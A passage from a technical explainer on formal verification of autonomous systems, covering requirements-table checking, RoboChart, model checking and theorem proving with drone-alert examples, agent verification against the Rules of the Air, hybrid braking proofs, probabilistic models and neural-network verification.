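The last entry should be "not overridden". As it stands, the bottom row has an overlap, because the coolant must be both off and on when the operator has overridden the system. It also has a gap, because the table gives no value when the pressure is too low and nobody has overridden the system, which is the situation the engineers built the controller to handle.

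For a row with conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the checker tests two formulas:

```
Coverage:       c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ   is always true
Disjointness:   cᵢ and cⱼ             is always false, for every pair i ≠ j
```

These tests need little computation because the checker can examine the table one row at a time, without exploring the states that the system might reach. On the requirements for the Navy's A-7 aircraft, the full analysis took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation. Two review teams had overlooked 17 missing cases, all failures of coverage. Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest that the teams missed them because a reader can spot an overlap by looking at the table, but can spot a gap only by knowing every value that a variable can take. Nine of the gaps arose because the tables ignored the third value of a single variable.

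The checker also reported 57 overlaps in the tables for mode changes. In one, an aircraft at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees could switch from inertial navigation to either of two other modes when its Doppler radar became available. A few of the 57 were probably harmless because the events that would cause them may never happen, but someone who knows the aircraft has to judge that.

The coverage test applies only to tables of conditions, like the faulty one above. In a table of events or mode changes, a variable keeps its old value whenever no listed event occurs, so there is formally no gap to find. The synthesis method defines modes and controlled variables by events, so if nobody draws a scenario in which a drone loses its radio link, the tables will have no entry for that event and the modelled drone will stay in its current mode. The checker can report a mode that the system can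 never enter, which sometimes points to a forgotten scenario. Otherwise, people have to notice the omission themselves, so the checker gives less protection against incomplete scenarios than Heitmeyer and Leonard's account implies.

### Drawing the model in RoboChart

RoboChart is a graphical language for robot software. Its core is a subset of the state machines in UML, a widely used family of software diagrams, but RoboChart gives them an exact mathematical meaning. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) use RoboChart to produce evidence for assurance cases. Their examples include a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

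A RoboChart model separates the robot from its software. The "robotic platform" lists the variables, operations and events that the hardware offers. For the drones, it might include an event for each new position report and an operation that displays an alert. "Controllers" contain the state machines that respond to the events and call the operations. The engineer can add clocks to include deadlines, such as the half-second limit, in the diagram, and can assign probabilities to a state machine's branches.

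A program called RoboTool then translates the drawing into CSP, a language for describing processes that communicate with each other, and the model checker FDR can analyse the result. RoboTool also produces a version for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. An engineer can therefore draw the robot once and use several verification tools without writing a model for each.

The engineer still has to state the properties. A simple one, such as the absence of deadlock (the system getting stuck), takes a line of near-English. More complex ones require an understanding of the CSP that RoboTool generates, including its naming conventions. RoboChart thus greatly reduces the expertise needed to write the model, but has less effect on the expertise needed to use it. Partly for this reason, Yan and colleagues developed templates for requirements. The platform also limits what a proof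 can cover. If the model includes an operation called "display alert", a proof can show that the software calls it in time, but not that the operator's screen works.

### Translating the program

When a program already consists of simple rules, software can translate it into a model. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes an example from a NASA project. A team including engineers from Collins Aerospace built a prototype autonomous co-pilot for small passenger aircraft in cities, using Soar, a framework for building agents from if-then rules. Their analysis had shown that the pilot and co-pilot together would have the desired properties if each met certain requirements, but the team had only assumed that the co-pilot met its requirements. They wanted to check this with the model checker nuXmv, which cannot read Soar, so they needed a translator.

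The translator turns the conditions of each rule into the conditions of a "case" statement, and the rule's actions into new values for variables. An invented take-off rule shows the idea:

```
Soar rule, in words:
    if the phase is "ready" and clearance is "yes", set the phase to "takeoff"

nuXmv:
    next(phase) := case
        phase = ready & clearance = yes : takeoff;
        TRUE                            : phase;
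    esac;
```

The line that starts with TRUE leaves the phase unchanged if no other line applies. Even this simple scheme can change a program's meaning, because nuXmv uses the first line whose condition is true, whereas Soar can fire several matching rules at once. A translator therefore has to handle rules that compete for the same variable. A proof about the translated model is evidence about the agent only if the translator gets such details right.

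Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the co-pilot handled an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing in a flight simulator, and that the team checked its requirements on the translated model. The team then added a function that learns how early a particular pilot wants a warning about the sensor, and proved every requirement again. This function learns a single threshold, which is much easier to model than a neural network.

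*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) extends the approach to ACT-R, another framework for rule-based agents, by turning both kinds of program into state machines for nuXmv. Its three test cases are small. In one, an agent that is hungry, thirsty or both decides what to do. Some tools check agent programs directly, without translating them.

### Learning a model from running code

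Much driving software isn't organized as a clear set of rules, and a supplier may not share the source code. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore tried active automata learning, in which a program feeds inputs to the software, records the responses and builds a state machine that reproduces them. They applied it to a MATLAB module from Zenuity that tracks the stages of a lane change.

Before the learner could start, the researchers had to isolate the module. The module called ten outside functions for information, and the researchers replaced each call with a true-or-false input. Together with three possible requests (stay in lane, move left or move right), this gave 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 combinations of inputs. They halved that number by discarding combinations that could never have an effect.

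They tried two algorithms. One was L*, a classic method that tests whether the program accepts particular sequences of inputs, builds a candidate state machine, and then checks whether the candidate is correct. They couldn't check this directly, so the learner ran large numbers of test sequences instead. After seven hours and about 500,000 queries, it had a partial model with eight states, and it ran out of memory before completing the model.

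The Modular Plant Learner finished in 68 seconds. It had the advantage of access to the program's internal variables, which let it recognise states it had already visited. Its model had 37 states and 687 transitions. A standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced the model to six states, which closely matched the developers' original seven-state design, in which two states behaved identically.

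The learned model also reproduced a known bug in the code. This is good evidence that the model copies the code faithfully, but it also shows why such a model cannot replace the requirements. Selvaraj acknowledges that the other checks, mainly comparing simulations and inspecting the models by eye, were not exhaustive. The experiment covered one module that the researchers already knew well. They also had to build the connection to MATLAB and define the inputs by hand, so an engineer with unfamiliar code would probably need much longer than 68 seconds.

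### What a model may leave out

The researchers replaced the ten function calls, which let the learned model combine the functions' outputs freely, even in ways the real functions might never produce. Model checking usually depends on this kind of simplification, called abstraction, which leaves out detail, because the number of states grows so fast. If each of the 258 variables in the weapons panel's specification had only two values, there would be more than 10⁷⁷ combinations. The laboratory's cut to 55 variables would reduce that to about 10¹⁶, and a model checker may never need to visit most of them.

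Heitmeyer describes two ways to make a model smaller. Engineers can remove variables that don't affect the property being checked, such as the colour scheme of a display when the property concerns a valve. They can also replace precise values with a few ranges. The coolant controller's modes represent water pressure as three ranges, because the controller's logic depends only on which range the pressure is in.

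A property proved on the abstract model carries over if the abstract model still allows everything that the detailed one can do. Let *D* be the set of runs of the detailed model and *A* the set of runs of the abstract one. Let *h* be the operation that removes the extra detail from a run, and *P* the set of runs that have the property. Then:

```
If  h(D) ⊆ A  and  A ⊆ P,  then  h(D) ⊆ P
```

The property being verified must depend only on details that the abstract model keeps. For example, if the model has no clock, nobody can use it to prove that the software meets a half-second deadline.

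A violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm, because *A* may contain runs that the detailed system can never produce. Suppose an engineer reduces a drone's battery charge to "ample", "low" and "empty". The abstract battery may go from low to empty in one step, so the model checker reports that the drone can crash on its way home. This is a false alarm if the real battery lasts another 20 minutes after the low-charge warning and home is never more than 10 minutes away. The engineer can replay the run on the detailed model to check whether it is possible, as the laboratory did for the weapons panel, or restore enough detail to the abstract model to rule it out.

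The more dangerous mistake is to leave out behaviour that can happen. For example, a proof that the drone eventually lands carries over to the detailed system only if the abstract model *A* includes every way the software can hang. Proofs that something is possible may also fail to carry over. An operator may be able to regain control in *A* but not in the detailed system, because the only run that allows it may be one that exists only in *A*.

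There is no complete, detailed model of the outside world to compare a formal model with. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) point out that a model of the environment is necessarily incomplete. If the only aircraft in the model are the operator's own drones, a proof that every collision course triggers an alert does not cover a passing helicopter.

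## Proving safety and service on the model

With a formal model and a formula for each requirement, engineers can try to prove that the model meets both drone alert requirements. The two main tools are a model checker, which searches every state the model can reach, and a theorem prover, which checks a logical argument that covers all those states without visiting them one by one.

### Searching every reachable state

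A model checker starts from the model's initial states, works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and so on. It records the states it has visited so it doesn't explore them twice. If the model is finite, the search eventually runs out of new states. If no state violates the property, the property holds in every run. If one does, the tool traces the path back to the start and prints it as a counterexample.

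A verification tool can check that a condition always holds by searching the model for a state that violates it. A requirement that something must eventually happen needs a different search, because no single state violates it. The tool looks for a loop that the model can enter and repeat forever without the required event happening.

Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides, describe a method that covers both cases. The tool builds a small machine that accepts only the runs that violate the property, and explores it alongside the model. If *M* is the set of the model's runs and *P* the set of runs with the property, the tool checks that no run is in *M* but outside *P*:

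```
M ∩ (not P) = ∅
```

Their example is a program that picks a whole number from 1 to 4 and moves it one step at a time towards 2. The property is that the number eventually equals 2, so a bad run is one in which it never does. The program has four possible runs, one for each starting number, and none of them is bad.

A model checker needs a formula that states the property and a model that is finite or that it can treat as finite. It then works automatically until it confirms the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory.

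### Two requirements and one display

In a constructed example of what such a search can reveal, two drones share an operator's display, which shows one alert at a time, each for 0.4 seconds. There are three kinds of alert: drone 1 has no target, drone 2 has no target, and the drones are on a collision course. The time limits are still 0.5 seconds for a collision alert and 1 second for a no-target alert.

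Suppose the display shows alerts in the order in which they arise. A model checker could return this counterexample:

| Time | Event | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Both drones lose their targets | Drone 1 has no target |
| 0.1 s | A collision course arises | Drone 1 has no target |
| 0.4 s | The first alert ends | Drone 2 has no target |
| 0.6 s | The deadline for the collision alert passes | Drone 2 has no target |
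| 0.8 s | The second alert ends | Collision course |

The collision alert appears after 0.7 seconds, which breaks the 0.5-second limit.

The obvious repair is to show a collision alert next, without interrupting the alert already on the display. A single collision alert then waits at most 0.4 seconds. This meets the collision requirement, but the other requirements still have to be checked.

But nothing in the model limits how often collision courses arise, and two drones flying close together in gusty wind might drift in and out of one several times a second. Suppose collision courses arise at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, and every 0.4 seconds after that. Drone 1 loses its target at 0.1 seconds. Each collision alert appears within 0.1 seconds, which meets its limit. But whenever the display becomes free, another collision alert is waiting, so the no-target alert never appears, and its deadline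 passes at 1.1 seconds. If the requirement had no deadline, the model checker would report the repeating 0.4-second cycle as a loop.

The engineers can rule this out by assuming that each of the three kinds of alert arises at most once in any 2 seconds. In the worst case, all three arise together and drone 1's alert comes last. It waits a total of 0.8 seconds for the collision alert and drone 2's alert, within its 1-second limit. Another collision alert cannot go ahead of it, because none can arise for 2 seconds after the first.

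The repair that fixed the safety requirement broke the service requirement, so engineers need to check both together after every change. Checking them together gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, found it viable to prove planning software correct, but identified an obstacle in the difficulty of anticipating how several desired properties interact.

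The final result also depends on an assumption about how the drones fly, which the display cannot enforce. If gusts cause three collision courses in a second, the proof does not guarantee that the no-target alert will appear in time. The engineers could instead program the display to treat repeated collision courses within 2 seconds as one. The software would then guarantee the limit on alerts, but the operator might get no new alert for a second collision course. Someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable and rewrite the collision requirement.

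### Proof by invariants

A simple model checker can handle this display if time advances in fixed steps of, say, a tenth of a second. But a real collision course could arise at 0.137 seconds. A theorem prover can cover every such moment by induction. The engineer proposes an invariant, *I*, which is a condition meant to hold in every reachable state, and then proves three statements with the tool's help:

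```
Start:    every initial state satisfies I
Step:     if a state satisfies I, so does every state that can follow it
Finish:   every state that satisfies I has the required property
```

Under the repaired rule, a collision alert never waits more than 0.4 seconds. If *w* is the time it has waited so far, the claim *w* ≤ 0.4 is true, but it can't serve as the invariant in a proof by induction. The induction step has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the display can never reach. In one such state, the collision alert has waited 0.4 seconds and the current alert still has 0.3 seconds to run. This state satisfies *w* ≤ 0.4, but a moment later *w* exceeds 0.4.

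The engineer therefore needs a stronger invariant that excludes it. Let *r* be the time left for the alert on the display:

```
Whenever a collision alert is waiting:   w + r ≤ 0.4
```

When the collision course arises, *w* is 0 and *r* is at most 0.4. As time passes, *w* grows and *r* shrinks by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. When *r* reaches 0, the collision alert appears. Since *r* is never negative, *w* never exceeds 0.4. The same proof would hold for a display shared by 50 drones, provided that only one collision alert is waiting at a time. A model checker would have to search a new and much larger model for each fleet size.

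To prove that a no-target alert eventually appears, the engineer needs a quantity that keeps shrinking, such as the number of alerts still ahead of it. Without the 2-second assumption, new collision alerts can keep this number from reaching zero, so the proof fails.

Theorem proving takes more work from the engineer, who usually has to find the invariant. A failed proof is also harder to interpret than a counterexample, because the property may be false, the invariant may be too weak, or the tool may have missed a proof that exists.

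### Too many states

Even the small display has many possible states. If the model advances time in steps of a tenth of a second, the display is either blank or showing one of three alerts with one to four steps left, which makes 13 possibilities. Each alert is either not waiting or has waited for 0 to 10 steps, which makes 12 possibilities. The total is 13 × 12³ = 22,464 combinations. To include the 2-second assumption, the model must also record how long ago each kind of alert last arose. That takes 21 values per alert and raises the total to about 208 million.

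Most of these combinations can never occur. For example, an alert that has waited three steps must have arisen three steps ago. A model checker that visits only reachable states can ignore the rest. But each added variable can still multiply the number of states, a problem known as state explosion, and tools manage it in several ways:

- They generate states during the search, so they can stop at the first violation without building the whole model.
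- They use partial-order reduction, which avoids trying both orders of two events when the order makes no difference.
- Symbolic model checkers represent a large set of states by one formula and process the whole set at once.
- Engineers can check one component at a time, under assumptions about the others, and combine the results by logical proof.

Engineers can also shrink the model first, as the Naval Research Laboratory did for the Navy's weapons control panel. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) explains that operators use the panel to monitor weapons and prepare them for launch. Faulty software could release a weapon early or injure an operator. The specification contained many real-valued variables, so it had infinitely many states.

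The team removed irrelevant variables and replaced precise values with a few ranges. These are the two reductions described earlier, in a form that a tool can apply automatically. The team reduced the model separately for each property, because a variable that is irrelevant to one may matter to another.

The team considered manual inspection impractical because each property depended on definitions scattered through the specification. The model checker Spin quickly found a run that violated one of the six safety properties. The team then replayed this run on the full specification in a simulator and confirmed that the fault was real and could damage the weapons system. Translating the specification, correcting errors, and finding and confirming the violation took slightly more than one person-week.

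Accounts of this case differ. In 1998, Heitmeyer and colleagues described one violation and estimated that the finished program would have 15,000 lines. The 2015 slides by Heitmeyer and Leonard give the larger figures cited earlier, six violations and about 30,000 lines, and list two weeks for the translation alone. The slides may describe later work on a larger version, but they do not explain the difference. The single violation is better documented than the six.

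### Search and proof on the same lane-change program

Selvaraj and colleagues tried both methods on Zenuity's lane-change module. They checked one requirement, that if the car changes lane, it must move to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had found a related fault, in which the car could indicate right and check for traffic on the right, but then move left once the right lane was clear.

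The team translated the code by hand for three tools:

| Tool | Method | Model or program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremica | Search | 20 variables; 1,522,117 reachable states | Violation found in under a second, with a counterexample of 43 events |
| TLC | Search | 250 lines of TLA+; 20 variables | Violation found, with a counterexample of 5 steps |
| SPARK | Proof | The module rewritten in SPARK, with conditions on its procedures | Inconclusive |

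In the Supremica model, the team added a dead-end state that the model enters if the car completes a lane change on the wrong side. They then used the tool to check whether the model could get stuck. The TLA+ counterexample is probably shorter because one of its steps can cover a whole function call, which the Supremica model splits into several events.

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada with tools for proving programs correct. The programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure runs, and the tools try to prove that the code meets those conditions. The team first wrote one condition for the whole module, which was not enough, and then added conditions to individual procedures. The tools proved most of them but warned that a few, including the lane-change requirement, might fail. The warning could have meant that the code was wrong or that the other conditions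 were too weak. The counterexamples from the two searches showed how the car could go the wrong way, so the code was wrong.

This comparison is a little unfair to SPARK, because the team wrote the code first and added the conditions afterwards. They concluded that they should have broken the requirement down into conditions first. They also found SPARK better suited to errors that crash a program, such as division by zero. Including these errors would have made the other two models much more complicated.

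The study covered one requirement and a fault much like one researchers already knew about. It shows that model checking can find such a fault in industrial code, but gives little evidence of how many unknown faults the method would find. The team found it harder to choose the right level of detail and state the properties than to learn the tools.

### Checking an agent's decisions

A whole aircraft or robot is usually too complex for either method. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore proposed formally verifying only the part that makes high-level decisions, which they call a rational agent. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot keeps to a route, while the agent picks the destination and decides what to do after a fault. Engineers would test the hardware and check the autopilot with mathematical analysis and simulation.

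This separation makes an exhaustive search feasible because the agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. For example, a message to the agent may indicate only whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold. There are then few enough possible messages for a tool to try every combination.

Programmers write the agent in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. These are technical terms: a belief is an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be wrong. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. Here is a simplified plan for an unmanned aircraft:

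```
When:   the agent gets the goal of handling an approaching aircraft
If:     it believes that it is in normal flight
Do:     set the direction to "right"
        add the belief that it is in emergency avoidance
```

Because the program stores its reasons for acting, engineers can prove properties of those reasons. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give this general form, where B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends" and F means "eventually":

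```
B( φ → F bad )  →  not I φ
```

If the agent believes that doing φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend to do φ. An agent that satisfies this condition can still cause an accident if its beliefs are wrong, but it never knowingly chooses a dangerous option.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend verifying an agent's decisions rather than their outcomes. They argue that nobody can prove what every action will lead to, because any model of the world is incomplete. They also point out that people judge human pilots by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. Certification of a manned aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to fly safely, whereas engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. This is a good argument for checking decisions, but these checks don't protect passengers from a collision caused by an agent's false belief.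 The researchers accept that the accuracy of the agent's beliefs needs a separate analysis.

The tool Agent Java PathFinder checks the agent program itself rather than a separate model that might differ from the code. It runs the program on a modified Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. The modified machine records every choice and can go back to try the alternatives. Whenever a message might arrive from a sensor, the tool explores one branch in which it arrives and one in which it doesn't.

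For instance, they verified that a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The tool checked this for every pattern of detections. The property holds even if the robot misses someone buried under rubble, because it concerns only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot has actually found a survivor or that the area really is empty, the engineers have to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly.

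The same method exposed faults in a program for a satellite that has to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocks it off course. If the satellite received a command to move elsewhere during the recovery, it could try to go to two places at once. The team found this fault when they failed to prove the service property that the satellite would eventually return to its path.

Fisher and Dennis extend the approach to choices that no ordinary rule covers. For example, an aircraft that is certain to crash may still be able to steer towards a school, a field of animals or a road. Engineers could rank the agent's concerns, with human life above animals and animals above property. They could then prove that if the agent's choice violates one concern, every other option violates a concern at least as serious. Such a proof shows that the agent follows the ranking. People still have to agree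 on the ranking, and the agent may be wrong about who is on the road.

### Unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested this approach on the UK's Rules of the Air, which pilots are supposed to follow. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and some depend on hard-to-formalise ideas such as another pilot's intentions. The team picked three clear ones:

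- If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The team gave priority to avoiding a collision.

The team built a simple model for Spin and an agent program with 44 plans, and both satisfied all three rules. Checking each rule took milliseconds in Spin and minutes or hours in the agent checker. To see whether the agent checker would catch a typical programming mistake, the team removed the priority for avoiding collisions. The aircraft then began to turn right to avoid a collision but turned left to follow its route. Checking the head-on rule revealed the fault.

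The team also made the agent more like a skilled pilot. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The new agent therefore turns left, which breaks the head-on rule as written. To allow this, the team replaced the formula with three separate ones, for when the other aircraft intends to turn left, intends to turn right, or has an unknown intention. The agent satisfied all three. The change is sensible, but the proof now shows that the agent follows the team's interpretation of the rule, which a regulator would have to accept.

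The original head-on formula also has a weakness. It requires that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it also believes its direction is to the right. In the code printed in the paper, the same plan sets the direction to the right and adds the belief about the approaching object, so an agent that ignored its sensor might never acquire that belief and would then satisfy the formula vacuously. A formula triggered by the sensor's message would avoid this problem.

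Webster, Cameron and colleagues expanded the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Fifteen describe good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing, and came from interviews with experts. The agent queried its seven subsystems one at a time, partly to limit the number of states. The team assumed that the sensors were always accurate.

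One formula covered three rules about avoiding collisions. It required that if the agent believed there was an intruding aircraft, the agent would eventually believe it had entered emergency avoidance. The formula sets no deadline, so the proof does not show that the agent reacts in time.

The most useful result was finding a fault in how the agent handled fuel readings. The agent received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted the old one at only two, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route without enough fuel. The tool reported the fault after 5 minutes and 41 seconds and had explored 28 new states by then. Simulated flights had missed it because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenarios.

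The team fixed the fault by adding one deletion and ran the check again. This time the tool took 1 hour and 58 minutes to explore 365 new states, or about 20 seconds per state, whereas Supremica had searched its 1.5 million states in under a second. The two tools' states are not directly comparable, because each of the agent checker's states can cover a great deal of Java code, but the difference shows how slow it can be to check a program directly. These runs date from 2012, so current computers would be faster.

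Checking the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others requires distances, which yes-or-no messages leave out, so the team added a simple model of two aircraft flying towards each other. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held every time.

The team then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's minimum separation to 929 feet, and the 500-foot rule still held when the team repeated the check. But if the rule had required 900 feet, the revised model would have satisfied it with the same sensor range, even though the aircraft in the simulator came closer than that.

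Webster and colleagues point out that adding physical detail can also make a check less general. The tool can try every pattern of warnings the agent might receive when the model uses a yes-or-no warning, but when it uses one intruder on a fixed course, the tool explores only the warnings this encounter produces.

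## Motion, chance and learned components

Most of the models described so far move from one state to the next in separate steps. But a car's position changes continuously, a radio link drops messages at random, and the software that detects pedestrians is usually a neural network, which has no readable rules. Engineers can still prove properties in all these cases, but the proofs need different mathematics and depend on different assumptions.

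### When a car must brake

A hybrid model joins discrete decisions to differential equations. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. The software chooses an acceleration *u*, the car moves for a short time according to the laws of motion, and the cycle repeats. If *x* is the car's position and *v* its speed, the motion between two decisions is:

```
x′ = v     v′ = u     for at most T seconds, while v ≥ 0
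```

Here the prime means the rate of change. *T* is the reaction time, the longest the car may have to wait for a new decision to take effect. The car can accelerate at up to *a* and can always brake at rate *b*.

Before letting the car accelerate, the software has to check that the car could still stop if the next decision came *T* seconds later. In that time the car travels up to *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of up to *v* + *aT*. A car that brakes from speed *w* stops after *w*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *w*/2, so it covers *w*²/2*b*. The total distance is therefore:

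```
D(v) = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b
     = v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)
```

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and has a reaction time of half a second could travel 7.75 metres and reach 16 m/s before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it would then need another 21.3 metres to stop. If the gap to the obstacle is 29.1 metres or less, the software must brake now. Braking immediately from 15 m/s takes only 18.75 metres, so accelerating during the half-second delay can add more than 10 metres.

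The proof uses this invariant:

```
gap > v²/2b
```

The gap exceeds the braking distance *v*²/2*b* at the start if the car is standing still with some space in front of it. While the car brakes, every metre it travels reduces both distances by one metre, so the difference between them stays the same. The car accelerates only if the gap exceeds *D*(*v*), which leaves enough room to stop from the higher speed. Since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, the gap never reaches zero.

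This argument works for any values of *a*, *b* and *T*, but the values for a particular car are environment assumptions. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². A car 30 metres from the obstacle passes the check, is allowed to accelerate for half a second, and then hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

### Ground robots in KeYmaera

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for robots that steer. The proof uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid models. The robots follow the dynamic window algorithm, which rejects any circular arc on which the robot could not stop in time and picks the best of the remaining arcs. The model lets the obstacle be anywhere, so one proof covers every obstacle. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but the researchers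 had to supply the invariants.

With stationary obstacles, the condition for accelerating is the formula for *D*(*v*) above. A robot moving at 1 m/s, with *a* and *b* both 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, needs a gap of about 0.6 metres. Moving obstacles are harder because no robot can stop someone from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved four different versions of safety:

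| Version | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It is standing still in any collision | They have a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | It also leaves them enough room to stop | They also have known brakes and reaction times |
| Passive orientation | It is passively safe towards obstacles it can see, and stays within the area it can observe | They have a known top speed |

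For passive safety, the robot's required gap must also include the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot reacts and stops. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the gap grows from 0.6 to 1.7 metres. (The paper prints 0.61 metres for this case too, but its formula gives 1.70.) With an obstacle 1.25 metres away, the robot's top safe speed falls from 1.48 to 0.77 m/s. In a doorway, with the frame 0.25 metres away, it falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. Another robot in the comparison, which reacts more slowly and must avoid faster obstacles, cannot enter the doorway.

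A robot that never moves satisfies every version in the table, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can make progress. One robot can reach a waypoint, and another can cross an intersection, provided that the other vehicle keeps moving and so cannot block the way forever. These two proofs show only that some sequence of choices gets the robot to its goal, and the software might not make those choices. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved that a robot with a stricter controller always reaches the waypoint before a deadline.

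*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies a related model to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The real controller computes steering with trigonometric functions, which make proofs difficult. The model instead allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved safety and progress for this model and checked whether simulated drives through part of Tokyo stayed within those limits.

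With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the model's conditions and reached its target in 84% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. The theorem did not apply to the rest, because the car broke a condition at the start or along the way. Whenever the car met all the conditions, it reached its target. This result is encouraging but rests on simulation, because the proof of progress again shows only that suitable choices exist.

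### What a failure probability depends on

A proof about motion can assume the worst case for every parameter, but the robot may then hardly be able to move. Mitsch and colleagues mention that the limit on obstacles' speed could instead come from a statistical distribution. Some obstacles will then exceed the limit, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities. The model gives each possible step a probability, and the tool works out how likely a run is to reach a failure. If the next step depends only on the current state, the model is a Markov chain. Let *x*(*s*) be the probability of eventual failure from state *s*, and P(*s*, *s*′) the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′:

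```
x(s) = 1                              if s is a failure
x(s) = 0                              if no failure is reachable from s
x(s) = sum over s′ of P(s,s′) · x(s′)   otherwise
```

In a constructed example based on the half-second collision alert, position reports arrive every tenth of a second, and the alert comes too late if the radio link drops four reports in a row after a collision course begins. The link drops 5% of reports overall, but interference comes in bursts, so after one dropped report the next has a 50% chance of being dropped. The calculation works backwards from the fourth dropped report. The probability of a late alert is 0.5 after three dropped reports, 0.25 after two, and 0.125 after one. When the collision course begins, it is 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.00625, or one late alert in 160 collision courses.

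If the engineers had assumed that losses were independent, they would have calculated a probability of 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Both models match the measured 5% loss rate, but the model with bursts gives a probability a thousand times as high. Over 1,000 separate collision courses, the chance of at least one late alert is 0.6% in the independent model and 99.8% in the model with bursts. A result such as "failure probability below *p*" therefore means little without the period it covers and the evidence for the model's probabilities, including how events depend on each other.

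Some models, called Markov decision processes, also contain choices with no known probability, such as which route an operator picks. The tool can compute the worst case by assuming the most harmful choice each time. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that give a range for each probability. If the chance of a second or later loss in a burst lies between 30% and 50%, the probability of a late alert lies between 0.00135 and 0.00625. This range is less precise than a single figure, but it better reflects the engineers' uncertainty if they have only a few hours of radio recordings.

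### What a proof about a neural network covers

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the parameters, so nobody writes down rules that an engineer could check one at a time. Verification instead treats the network as a function *N* and proves a bound on its output for a whole set of inputs:

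```
for every input x in X, the output N(x) is in Y
```

A tiny network shows how this works. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and its output is:

```
y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 0.8. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so *y* is at most 1. This bound is too loose because no single input gives both extremes. The tool can split the input range and bound *y* on each piece. For inputs from 0 to 0.5, *y* is at most 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.75, it is at most 0.75. From 0.75 to 1, the second term is at least 0.25, so *y* is again at most 0.75. All three bounds are below 0.8, which proves the property. Leading tools use tighter bounds and graphics processors, but they also split hard cases into easier ones.

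The method suits networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so an engineer can define "an intruder is straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each input and prove that the network never advises flying on.

A camera image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. An engineer who could write one would hardly need the network. This is why "recognises every pedestrian" cannot yet serve as the property in a proof. Researchers usually start from one correctly labelled photograph *x*₀ and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the label:

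```
if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀,
then label(x) = label(x₀)
```

Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they are all nearly identical to the original photograph. It does not cover the same pedestrian a second later. In one set of test problems for indoor robots, the proofs cover camera movement of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers use a second network to generate images, such as a car at a chosen distance under varying conditions. The tool then checks that the first network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce. This is closer to what a driver would mean by recognising a car. But the generator is itself a model of the world, so someone has to validate it.

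### The 2026 competition

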